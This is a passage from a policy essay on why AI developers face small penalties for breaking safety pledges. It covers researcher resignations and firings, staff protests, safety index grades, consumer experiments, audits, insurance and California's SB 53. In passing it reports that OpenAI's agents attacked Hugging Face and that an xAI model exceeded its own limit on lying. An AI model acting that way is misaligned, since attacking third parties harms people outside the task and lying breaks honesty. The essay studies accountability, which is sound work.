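The departures that autumn were more openly about safety. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and thought AI needed the rigor of a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear. He argued that this guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable, in an essay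 quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safeguards. Simon described Robinson as the latest of several tech workers to quit over AI safety in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026).

Robinson was objecting to iterative deployment, which was OpenAI's declared policy. Benton (2026) argued in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition makes every leading developer spend too little on safety. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. He did not mention the promise to pause, which Anthropic had dropped six months before he left.

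Researchers have also joined developers they might have been expected to avoid. In February 2026 OpenAI hired its head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before OpenAI, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Joe Carlsmith, who had studied AI risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he was moving to Anthropic to help design Claude's character.

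### The October dismissals

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. A week later the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies in which they denied doing anything wrong.

Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied, as quoted in Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

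Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. According to the letter, she had access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable by human monitors. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything and had coordinated with board members and senior executives. All three denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

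OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly violated its information policies, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes the researchers lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

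Outsiders cannot settle this, because OpenAI has not said what the violations were. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can share information to make a model safer and still break a confidentiality rule. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI was writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way. That makes it harsh to dismiss people for misjudging those policies.

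Even without knowing who was right, other employees who can't tell which contacts with outside evaluators are safe may avoid some that OpenAI would have allowed. In 2024, OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had helped oust Altman, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

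A developer that punishes disclosure lowers the chance that a breach comes to light. Dismissals can therefore make a future breach more profitable, even when they are justified.

### What the flow data show

The best-known figures on how many people leave come from SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025). It found that 80 percent of Anthropic's employees were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. If people left at a steady rate, Anthropic was losing about 11 percent a year and OpenAI about 18 percent. Engineers were also eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The ratio for DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favor.

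These figures fit the idea that a reputation for safety helps a company keep its staff, but they are weak evidence for it. SignalFire is a venture capital firm that invests in technology, and its figures cover engineers and other employees, not only people who work on safety. Meta and DeepMind also had very different reputations from OpenAI's, yet Meta retained a smaller share of its staff than OpenAI did, and DeepMind retained almost as large a share as Anthropic.

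The eight-to-one ratio may partly reflect the companies' sizes. If OpenAI had 3,000 engineers and Anthropic had 1,000, and 1 percent of each company's engineers moved to the other, thirty people would go to Anthropic and ten to OpenAI. The ratio would be three to one even though engineers at both companies were equally likely to switch. If SignalFire's ratio counts people in this way, then with these sizes an engineer at OpenAI would have been about 2.7 times as likely to switch as one at Anthropic. A fast-growing company also has more jobs to offer.

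SignalFire collected its data before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and before the agent incidents. For 2026, the public evidence is mostly individual cases. Chang reported that several former OpenAI employees had moved to Anthropic by July. Bot Mutiny reports that in October Robinson described himself as one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees after only three and a half years. This is weak evidence of high turnover, because OpenAI had only about 770 employees in November 2023 and has grown enormously since. Even if nobody had quit, anyone who joined before then would now have been there longer than most colleagues.

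In the table, both people who went straight to a rival did so in 2024. The two known destinations in 2026 were an independent evaluator and a poetry course. The numbers are too small to establish a trend, but a shift away from rivals would make sense. In 2024 a researcher unhappy with OpenAI could reasonably regard Anthropic as a more cautious employer. By late 2026 Anthropic had weakened its own policy and disclosed its own incidents, so such a researcher had less reason to move there.

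### Safety, money and prospects

A researcher can leave for both better pay and safer practices. Anthropic's valuation rose about 24-fold between March 2025 and its flotation. At the price OpenAI was still seeking in December 2026, its valuation would have risen only about fourfold since March 2025. New shares reduced individual employees' gains, but someone who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in early 2025 probably did very well. Nobody could have been sure of that in advance, but many must have hoped for it.

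Money can also keep dissatisfied employees from leaving. Companies usually hand over promised shares in installments, so someone who is due $10 million in shares spread evenly over four years and resigns after one gives up $7.5 million. Employees lose less by leaving once they have received their shares and can sell them. If many people resign after a company goes public or lets employees sell shares, it may therefore only mean that they can now afford to act on old complaints.

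A person's stated motive for leaving is most convincing when leaving costs them money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI's governance team in 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. OpenAI was then asking departing employees to promise not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, even though the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and said it would not take back anyone's shares.

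These agreements also distort the record, because people who signed them could not say publicly that they left over safety. Others may cite safety because it sounds better than a quarrel with a manager. The table could therefore list safety as a reason too often or too rarely.

The following month, a group of current and former employees published an open letter asking developers not to retaliate against staff who disclose risks after internal complaints have failed. About half of the signatories were anonymous, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). This suggests that protest also carried risks for people who still had jobs.

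### What the departures cost

The clearest losses were safety projects. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team the same month its leaders left, and it moved Brundage's team into other departments when he resigned. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a new vice president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) notes that this was the second such merger in less than two years.

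Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at technology companies in which executives lose interest in a critical team, its members speak out, and the company dissolves it and says its work is now everyone's responsibility. Merging a safety team into other teams can have a better purpose, since safety staff who work beside the people building a model may influence it earlier. In either case the company chose to give up expertise and saved salaries and computing power, so disbanding a safety team isn't necessarily a financial loss.

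The departures did not obviously hurt OpenAI's products. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he estimated 16 people remained in August 2024 of the about 30 who had worked there on the long-term safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work). OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, the next month. It might have done so sooner with a larger staff, but it still led the field at that time.

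Replacing safety leaders costs money. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, it offered $555,000 a year plus shares, a trivial salary for a company of its size. A developer with a bad reputation might also have to pay a premium to everyone it hires. If a developer caught breaking a pledge had to pay 10 percent more to 1,000 researchers whose packages average $2 million, the extra $200 million a year would be worth $2 billion today at an interest rate of 10 percent. With an even chance of being caught, the expected cost would be $1 billion, half of the $2 billion gain in the earlier example. If only 100 researchers demanded the premium, the expected cost would fall to 5 percent of the gain.

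The departures that did by far the most damage came before any of the current pledges existed. In 2020 and 2021 a group of researchers and executives, including Dario Amodei, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. They disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's direction, including on safety. Five years later Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among American businesses and reached a higher valuation, and no boycott has done OpenAI comparable damage.

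Anthropic's success penalized OpenAI too late and too unpredictably to deter any particular breach. It also gave OpenAI a powerful rival, and in a closer race developers have more to gain by cutting corners on safety. Sutskever and Murati later founded AI companies too. If each dispute over safety produces another competitor, researchers who leave because of the race may speed it up.

How a departure affects safety depends partly on where the researcher goes. Leike continued his alignment research at Anthropic, so the field kept it. But OpenAI lost someone who had argued inside the company for more safety work, and Anthropic gained a respected researcher who could help it recruit. Less than two years later, Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause. Researchers who move to a more cautious developer reward its caution only if they are prepared to leave again when it becomes less cautious.

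### The threat that restored Sam Altman

The most successful threat by AI employees had little to do with a safety pledge. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. About 96 percent of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back. According to Gizmodo, the 739 signers included Sutskever, who had supported the dismissal. Altman returned within five days.

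Microsoft had offered the employees jobs, so they could carry out the threat at little risk. They also had a single demand that the board could meet immediately. Many stood to gain financially if the board agreed, because the turmoil had put a pending sale of employees' shares in doubt. The sale went ahead in early 2024.

The episode shows that researchers and engineers can defeat a developer's leaders when they act together. But the board they defeated belonged to a nonprofit meant to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit, and it was one of the few bodies that could have held the company to its promises. A skipped safety test would be much less likely to unite 96 percent of the staff, because most would know little about it, some would dispute the facts, and all would own shares that might lose value.

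### What the protests of 2026 changed

The largest public statement by AI employees in 2026 also had their employers' approval. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which appeared in July after the Hugging Face attack, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. It had 1,171 signatories from leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signatories were OpenAI employees.

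Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition from their official accounts. Meta's chief scientist signed it, but chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued against such ideas on the same day. The signatories did not use the petition to accuse any company of breaking its word or to threaten resignations. Their emphasis on how competition prevents each company from slowing down alone even supported the reason Anthropic had given for dropping its promise to pause. Still, the petition showed that worry about the pace of AI extended well beyond safety teams, to people whose departure would delay products.

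The protests became less comfortable for employers in September, when Coxon resigned and publicly attacked Anthropic's safety practices. Several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. Evan Hubinger, who had been Benton's manager, said he put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 percent. One person's resignation drew attention while others stayed to press the complaint, a combination of exit and voice that would be advisable under Hirschman's theory.

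OpenAI researchers openly criticized a pro-AI political group that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had funded. Brockman scrapped plans to give it another $25 million. Employees also told Curi they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. In September Altman publicly promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, according to Korbak and colleagues.

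These are larger concessions than customers have won over safety pledges, but staff pressure was not the only cause. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's policy positions were based on what it saw in its own technology. Executives were also adjusting to political anger about AI. Once they expected some regulation to pass, they had reason to support bills they could influence. The donation is the clearest case of staff pressure working, because the researchers had criticized that group specifically and Brockman could cancel the payment on his own.

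Employees may also have made it harder for companies to abandon their commitments. Curi reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the two sides' dispute earlier in the year. If the researchers helped preserve Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons, that would be the closest known case of staff enforcing a commitment at real cost to the company. But Anthropic's leaders had already refused the Pentagon's terms, so the researchers were probably reinforcing management's existing position.

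This influence drew criticism in Washington, where a source close to the administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, although a White House official praised the company as a partner. The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni came in the same week as Brockman's reversal. Whatever the reason for them, the dismissals reminded other employees that management could also cut off discussion.

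Anthropic decided in November to delay training its next model, the kind of step many protesters had wanted, but there is no public evidence of how much employees influenced the decision.

### Should safety-minded staff leave?

On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, urged safety-minded employees to quit the leading developers. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argued that safety work inside these companies does too little to slow the AI race and sometimes conflicts with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. On this view, a safety researcher who fixes a model's worst faults may be helping the company release it and start on a more dangerous one.

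Bengio also wanted to recruit them. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he announced that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to it. He therefore has an interest in researchers leaving, but LawZero also answers a practical objection to leaving, which is that they need somewhere else to do useful work.

Bengio concedes that there are real reasons to stay, particularly access to far more information and resources than the public has. For example, the outside investigators in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack needed someone like Korbak inside OpenAI to work with. Korbak, Wang and Balesni did not ask anyone to resign, and ended their letter by urging their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission.

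Many safety researchers also fear that less careful people would replace them. Benton describes former colleagues as caught between leaving their work to such people and taking part in something that could cause enormous harm. The weight this fear deserves depends on the job. A company could quickly replace someone who runs routine tests, but not someone whose judgment executives trust when deciding whether to release a model. Staying is hardest to defend for someone who has no influence over decisions and no information that outsiders lack.

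Coxon, in remarks quoted by Bengio, said that many of his colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and tried only to do their own work as safely as possible. Researchers who think this way neither leave nor object, so their employer gets their skills and the credibility of having them on staff, with little risk of losing either.

Researchers give a developer a reason to keep a pledge only if their leaving depends on whether it breaks the pledge. Suppose that 50 researchers are worth $100 million each to a company. If they all leave now, it loses $5 billion whether or not it later breaks a pledge. If they all stay whatever happens, it loses nothing by breaking one. But if they stay and warn that they will leave together if the company breaks a specific pledge, the breach costs $5 billion, more than the $2 billion gain in the earlier example. OpenAI's employees made this kind of threat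 in 2023 to get Altman reinstated, but no group of comparable size has publicly made one to defend a safety framework.

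## Why the penalties are small, and what could enlarge them

The boycott over the Pentagon contract was the only reaction to AI developers' conduct since 2024 that was sudden and large enough for outsiders to see clearly, and it faded within months. The response may be weak because the pledges are too vague for anyone to show that a developer broke them, or because outsiders can't check whether developers kept them. The harm may also fall on people who aren't customers, or customers may see no better company to switch to.

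### Vague wording, secrecy and harm to strangers

Vague wording may not be the main reason the penalties are small. If it were, a developer should lose more by breaking a precise pledge than a vague one, but xAI broke a precise pledge without a visible penalty. It had set a numerical limit on lying, and Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded that limit by more than 20 percentage points. Grok's share of American chatbot users still rose over the following months, though that growth had other causes and few people ever heard about the score.

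Developers choose the wording of their pledges, and vague wording helps them dispute an accusation. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine developers, found that safety frameworks rarely express their thresholds as numbers. OpenAI's framework lets the company's leaders override its Safety Advisory Group. xAI's framework doesn't say who has the authority to act when a model crosses a threshold, so the reviewers considered its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

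Secrecy is just as common. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI zero for disclosure of basic facts about their models, such as size and components. According to the Future of Life Institute, almost no developer obtains a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing a model only after employees had been using it widely for some time, so nobody independent had assessed the risks of that earlier use.

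But secrecy can't explain why business customers stayed with OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI announced the attack itself. The attack wasn't a proven breach of a pledge, but if customers stayed after an admitted break-in, they seem unlikely to leave because a developer skipped a safety test.

Whether the harm fell on a developer's own customers or on strangers explains more of the record. Most of the victims of the Hugging Face attack and of Grok's images were not the developers' customers, whereas the Pentagon contract raised the prospect that ChatGPT's own users might be surveilled. Still, some boycotters and several of the researchers who resigned were acting on behalf of strangers.

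### Nobody has a clean record

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index twice a year, partly to create "reputational pressure" on developers. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected public documents, news reports, test results and survey answers up to June 3. They sorted this evidence into 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using fixed standards rather than comparing the companies with one another. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

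| Developer | Score out of 4.3 | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Grade for safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C− |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F |
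| Mistral | 0.33 | F | — | F |

Anthropic stayed at the top even though it had replaced its promise to pause with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. The reviewers found that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also retreated. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if rivals release risky models without similar safeguards. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but it can't have caused OpenAI's clause, which was added in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change.

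The grades are open to several criticisms. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several prominent reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies that release their model weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report. Reviewers also decide for themselves how much each indicator counts, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed.

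Even the headline that no company scored above a C+ depends on rounding. A B− starts at 2.7, and the institute rounds down. If it had rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have received a B−, OpenAI a C+ and xAI a D−.

The grades also don't measure how safely a model behaves in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns. Indexes based on documents can reward paperwork, a complaint the research group EleutherAI made about an early edition of Stanford's transparency index. GPT-4 received half the points for "Methods" in that edition, although OpenAI had disclosed nothing of substance about how it built the model.

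Only 0.38 points separate Anthropic and OpenAI, so a customer who left one for the other would gain little assurance. This may help explain why so few have moved for safety reasons, but it doesn't explain why customers join a developer with a much worse record. Three months after xAI received an F, its business adoption grew faster than any other developer's in Ramp's data.

### What buyers would give up for a safer system

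Surveys usually find that people want AI to be safe, but few studies measure what they would give up for it. The best tool for measuring this is a discrete choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between products that differ in several features. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) explains that the method assumes people pick the option they value most, so their choices show how much they value each feature.

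Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, ran such an experiment with 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each person was shown two imaginary subscription plans six times, and each time chose one or took neither. The plans differed in price, in whether employees or contractors could read conversations, in whether the company trained its models on them and in whether answers contained advertising. A feature's dollar value is its effect on people's choices divided by the effect of a one-dollar difference in price.

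| Feature | Value per month | Increase in the chance of choosing the plan |
|---|---|---|
| No human reads conversations | $11.20 | 11.6 percentage points |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 6.7 points |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 3.1 points |

All three features protect the person who pays. The experiment didn't ask people to pay for a developer that runs its promised tests, so we can't tell from it what such a developer would gain. We can still make a rough guess if we assume that buyers value a kept safety pledge as much as a promise not to train on their conversations. Breaking the pledge would then cut a developer's share of buyers from 50 to about 47 percent when two plans are otherwise identical, a loss of 6 percent of its customers. That is more than the 4 percent needed to deter the hypothetical developer that would gain $2 billion from a breach.

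Every participant in the experiment, however, saw the plan's terms. In real life, about 60 percent of users did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. If only one buyer in ten knew about a broken safety pledge, the loss would fall to 0.6 percent. Zou also found that users who knew their assistant's training policy took more steps to protect their privacy, and that knowing the policy mattered more than an extra point of concern on a five-point scale. The money values are also hypothetical, since nobody had to pay.

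Other studies come no closer to measuring how much consumers value a developer's conduct. Asia Research News' *AI assistants offer challenging choice* describes an experiment in which 833 Japanese adults gave more weight to an assistant's ability to explain its decisions than to its performance. Its lead researcher still called transparency secondary to cost for many consumers. *Demand for Conversational AI*, by Ash, Capozza and Galletta, studied 1,989 Americans and found that privacy and a price of zero increased their interest in AI companions and assistants. In *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, Lee and Yang (2026) planned an experiment with about 5,000 Americans, but the features in its registered design are performance, access, price and type of provider.

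People's stated priorities are a poor substitute for such evidence. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes data from late 2023, when 1,396 people said what they wanted from AI and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. On a scale of 0 to 100, they gave safety an average importance of 80.5, behind helpfulness, factual accuracy and fluency. They later scored their favorite answers at 85.1 for safety, higher than for any other quality, but rated safety only 72.1 as a reason for choosing them. They may have noticed that an answer was safe without preferring it for that reason.

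Chen and colleagues also found that features the survey did not mention, such as an answer's length, predicted ratings at least as well as text-based measures of the qualities people said they wanted. Safety in this study meant the safety of the answers people saw, so a developer's testing, which they don't see, should influence their choices even less.

A better experiment would add a line to the subscription plans in Zou's experiment saying whether an outside auditor had confirmed that the developer kept its safety pledges. Some participants could be told that a breach would endanger users, and others that it would endanger only the public. Comparing how much less each group would pay for a plan without the auditor's confirmation would show how much smaller the penalty is when users themselves are not at risk.

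### The case for a race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that competition can improve safety. When it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it hoped other developers would adopt similar policies and start a "race to the top". On this view, visible safety work makes a company more attractive to researchers, customers and lawmakers. Its rivals copy the work to remove that advantage, and the leader must then do something better to stand out. Amodei has cited interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which Anthropic pursued before it had any commercial use and which other developers then expanded.

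This argument is stronger than it first appears because it only requires rivals to believe that a reputation for safety is worth having, even if customers punish no one. If every developer improved its safety to avoid falling behind, there would be few visible penalties, so the lack of them is not evidence against the argument.

Safety frameworks spread much as Anthropic had hoped. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, the month sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish them. In the July index, Google DeepMind gets credit for adding manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models to its framework, and Meta for describing threats in more detail.

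Delaney and colleagues expected in 2024 that a trusted name would win cautious business customers. They also argued that safety research protects a company from the reputational damage of a large accident. A bank that fears an embarrassing failure could reasonably pay more for a supplier known for caution, and Anthropic's success with first-time business buyers fits this.

Critics reply that developers copy what is easy and visible. Publishing a framework is easier than keeping a promise to stop, and the largest developers have weakened their promises to stop. Some reviewers for the index saw a danger of "safety-washing", in which companies market their products as safer even though they differ only marginally on the largest risks. Approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States could also explain why developers improved their frameworks in 2026. In a *Los Angeles Times* interview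 carried by Magzter, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the lack of regulation puts companies in a "race to the bottom".

The evidence on trust is also mixed. Zou found that among people who could compare Claude with each rival, 59 percent trusted it more than ChatGPT and 66 percent trusted it more than Gemini. But Claude was the main assistant of only 7 percent of users. Among people who knew of Claude but hadn't used it, 41 percent placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 percent of its users. Among the equivalent non-users of ChatGPT and Gemini, 54 percent did so for ChatGPT and 60 percent for Gemini. Trust in Claude therefore seems to come largely from using it, or from the kind of person who chooses it, rather than from a reputation for caution that attracts new users.

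Purchasing records could provide stronger evidence for the claim about business customers. If a trusted name matters, firms with the most to fear from an accident should favor the developer with the better safety record, even when a rival's model is cheaper and equally good. They should also buy less from that developer if its record worsens. But business adoption of Anthropic's products rose faster than ever in the month after the company dropped its promise to pause. Cautious customers may value Anthropic's general image, but there is no sign that this promise affected their purchases.

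### Public grades

A grade could increase the share of customers who leave after a breach by making it easier to see which competitor is better. The standard example comes from Los Angeles County, which in January 1998 began giving restaurants hygiene grades to post in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003) studied the effect of these grades in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, using inspection records, sales tax data and hospital admissions.

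Before the cards, diners could not easily tell which kitchens were clean. Afterwards, revenue rose by about 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by about 1 percent at those with a C. Inspection scores improved, and Jin and Leslie estimated that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent. The gap in revenue changes between an A and a C, almost 7 percentage points, would deter the hypothetical AI developer.

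Later research undermined the health result. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that a huge salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California shortly before the grades began, and that admissions fell as the outbreak ended. The same apparent benefit appeared in neighboring counties that had not changed their grading. These findings concern illness and do not show that diners ignored the cards. But grades can also lose their meaning when inspectors give nearly every restaurant an A, as Ho had found in San Diego.

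An experiment suggests that simple labels help people choose between AI systems. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants performed tasks over repeated rounds, either alone or by handing a decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. Showing each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped people avoid the poor systems enough to offset a doubling in their number.

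The label did not make people use AI more, and it worked less well when most systems were bad. In such a market, even people with full information delegated only about 58 percent of their decisions to systems that were right nine times in ten. Erlei and colleagues studied accuracy, which benefits the user directly.

Restaurant hygiene grades concern the health of the customers who read them, while AI safety grades mostly concern the public, and customers don't see them when they subscribe. The AI Safety Index may influence developers more than their customers. Tegmark told Axios that it was already affecting discussions inside companies, and cited the growing number that answered its survey as a sign that they care. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026, but xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition.

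### Independent checks

An independent check raises p, the chance that outsiders detect a breach and are believed. If that chance rose from 50 to 90 percent, the threat of losing 2.2 percent of its future profit, rather than 4 percent, would be enough to make the hypothetical developer keep its pledge. METR's examination of Anthropic's research in November 2026 was one such check, and it led Anthropic to change what it told investors within days. However, Anthropic controlled the evidence and redacted much of it, which weakened the check.

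Payment is another weakness. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer money to their outside testers, which may discourage testers from delivering bad news. Research on pollution suggests this problem is serious but fixable. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) tested a system in which the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck their measurements.

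In the Gujarat experiment, these auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution. An AI version might have developers pay into a fund that a public body uses to hire evaluators. But Gujarat's regulator could punish polluters, so the experiment doesn't show that accurate audits would work when only customers can respond. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging whether a company looked hard enough for a dangerous ability in its model.

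### Purchase contracts

A buyer can write a pledge into its contract, so that breaking it costs the developer money. Suppose customers who account for 10 percent of the hypothetical developer's future profit could cancel immediately after a breach. If half of them left for good, the developer would lose 5 percent of its future profit, enough to deter it. But customers who don't care about a risk to strangers might never cancel. A fixed payment for each breach would work better, because even indifferent customers have a reason to collect money.

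The US government already enforces some security promises this way. In 2022 the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9 million to settle claims that it had misrepresented how well it met cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts. A former employee brought the case and received a share of the settlement. A similar contract term for AI could reward insiders for reporting a skipped test, even if it harmed no one.

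Ordinary companies have less power to penalize a developer through a contract. American courts generally refuse to enforce a fixed payment that is far larger than the buyer's likely loss, and a customer may lose nothing when a developer endangers someone else. Small customers also have to accept the developer's standard terms.

Large buyers decide which promises matter to them, and can use contract terms to weaken a safety pledge as easily as to strengthen one. A July 2025 executive order told US agencies to require political neutrality from the language models they buy, and to make the supplier pay decommissioning costs if an agency ends the contract over a violation. The Pentagon used its purchasing power to demand that Anthropic remove safety limits.

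### Insurance

An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect the companies it insures and charge careless ones more. Unlike most of a developer's customers, it would employ specialists to read the safety framework and ask for proof. If an insurer permanently raised the hypothetical developer's premium by $100 million a year after a breach, the present value of the increase would be $1 billion at an interest rate of 10 percent. If the chance of detection were 50 percent, the expected cost would be a quarter of the gain from the breach.

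Insurers have begun to offer such cover on a small scale. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems that it has first assessed technically. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup founded in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against a published standard. These policies mostly protect businesses against errors by the AI systems they sell or use, so their terms need not depend on whether a leading developer kept its pledges about catastrophic risk.

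Much of the insurance industry, however, has moved toward excluding AI from its coverage. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that large American insurers were asking regulators to let them exclude AI from business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of liability policy.

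These exclusions could make business customers more careful, because a firm that has to pay for an AI accident itself has more reason to examine its supplier. But if an exclusion applies to all AI, developers that keep their word gain nothing from it, and insurers who might have noticed which developers do so won't be inspecting them. Insurance also covers harm to third parties only to the extent that courts would make the developer compensate them. No private policy could pay for the worst accidents that safety frameworks describe, so insurers would have little reason to charge for the full risk.

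### A legal duty to follow one's own framework

California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, adds a penalty that does not depend on buyers. Only the state's attorney general can seek the fines, and the state can act even if every customer is happy with the product and all the danger falls on other people. The earlier condition for keeping a pledge becomes

p × s × V + f × F ≥ G

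where F is the fine and f is the chance that the state proves a violation and collects it.

The maximum fine of $1 million per violation adds almost nothing to this sum. With an even chance of paying it, the hypothetical developer would face an expected fine of $500,000, or 0.025 percent of its $2 billion gain. The state would have to prove 4,000 separate violations for fines alone to deter the breach. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue on developers of general-purpose models. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, and an even chance of paying it would offset more than a third of the gain.

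SB 53 may do more by making breaches easier to detect. It protects employees who report serious dangers, prohibits materially false statements about whether a developer follows its framework, and requires developers that make a major change to their framework to publish their reasons within 30 days. A court's finding against a developer would also be harder to dismiss than a watchdog group's complaint, such as the one about GPT-5.3-Codex. In the British study, though, investors reacted to official findings only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors.

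OpenAI's agreement with the attorney general over its corporate restructuring shows how a company may treat an enforceable promise. The agreement gave the nonprofit that controls OpenAI a year to appoint another director from outside the for-profit company's board. The nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, according to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*. The site criticizes the nonprofit for doing only the minimum, since just two of its eleven directors are now independent of the company's board. But the nonprofit met its deadline, whereas xAI missed the one for its voluntary framework. Appointing a director is much easier than delaying a model, so this is weak evidence of whether companies would keep harder promises.

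Because SB 53 lets developers write the rules they must follow, it also gives them a reason to promise less, as Anthropic's separate, thinner document for California suggests. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by specifying some tests and thresholds themselves, or by requiring an outside auditor to approve each developer's framework.
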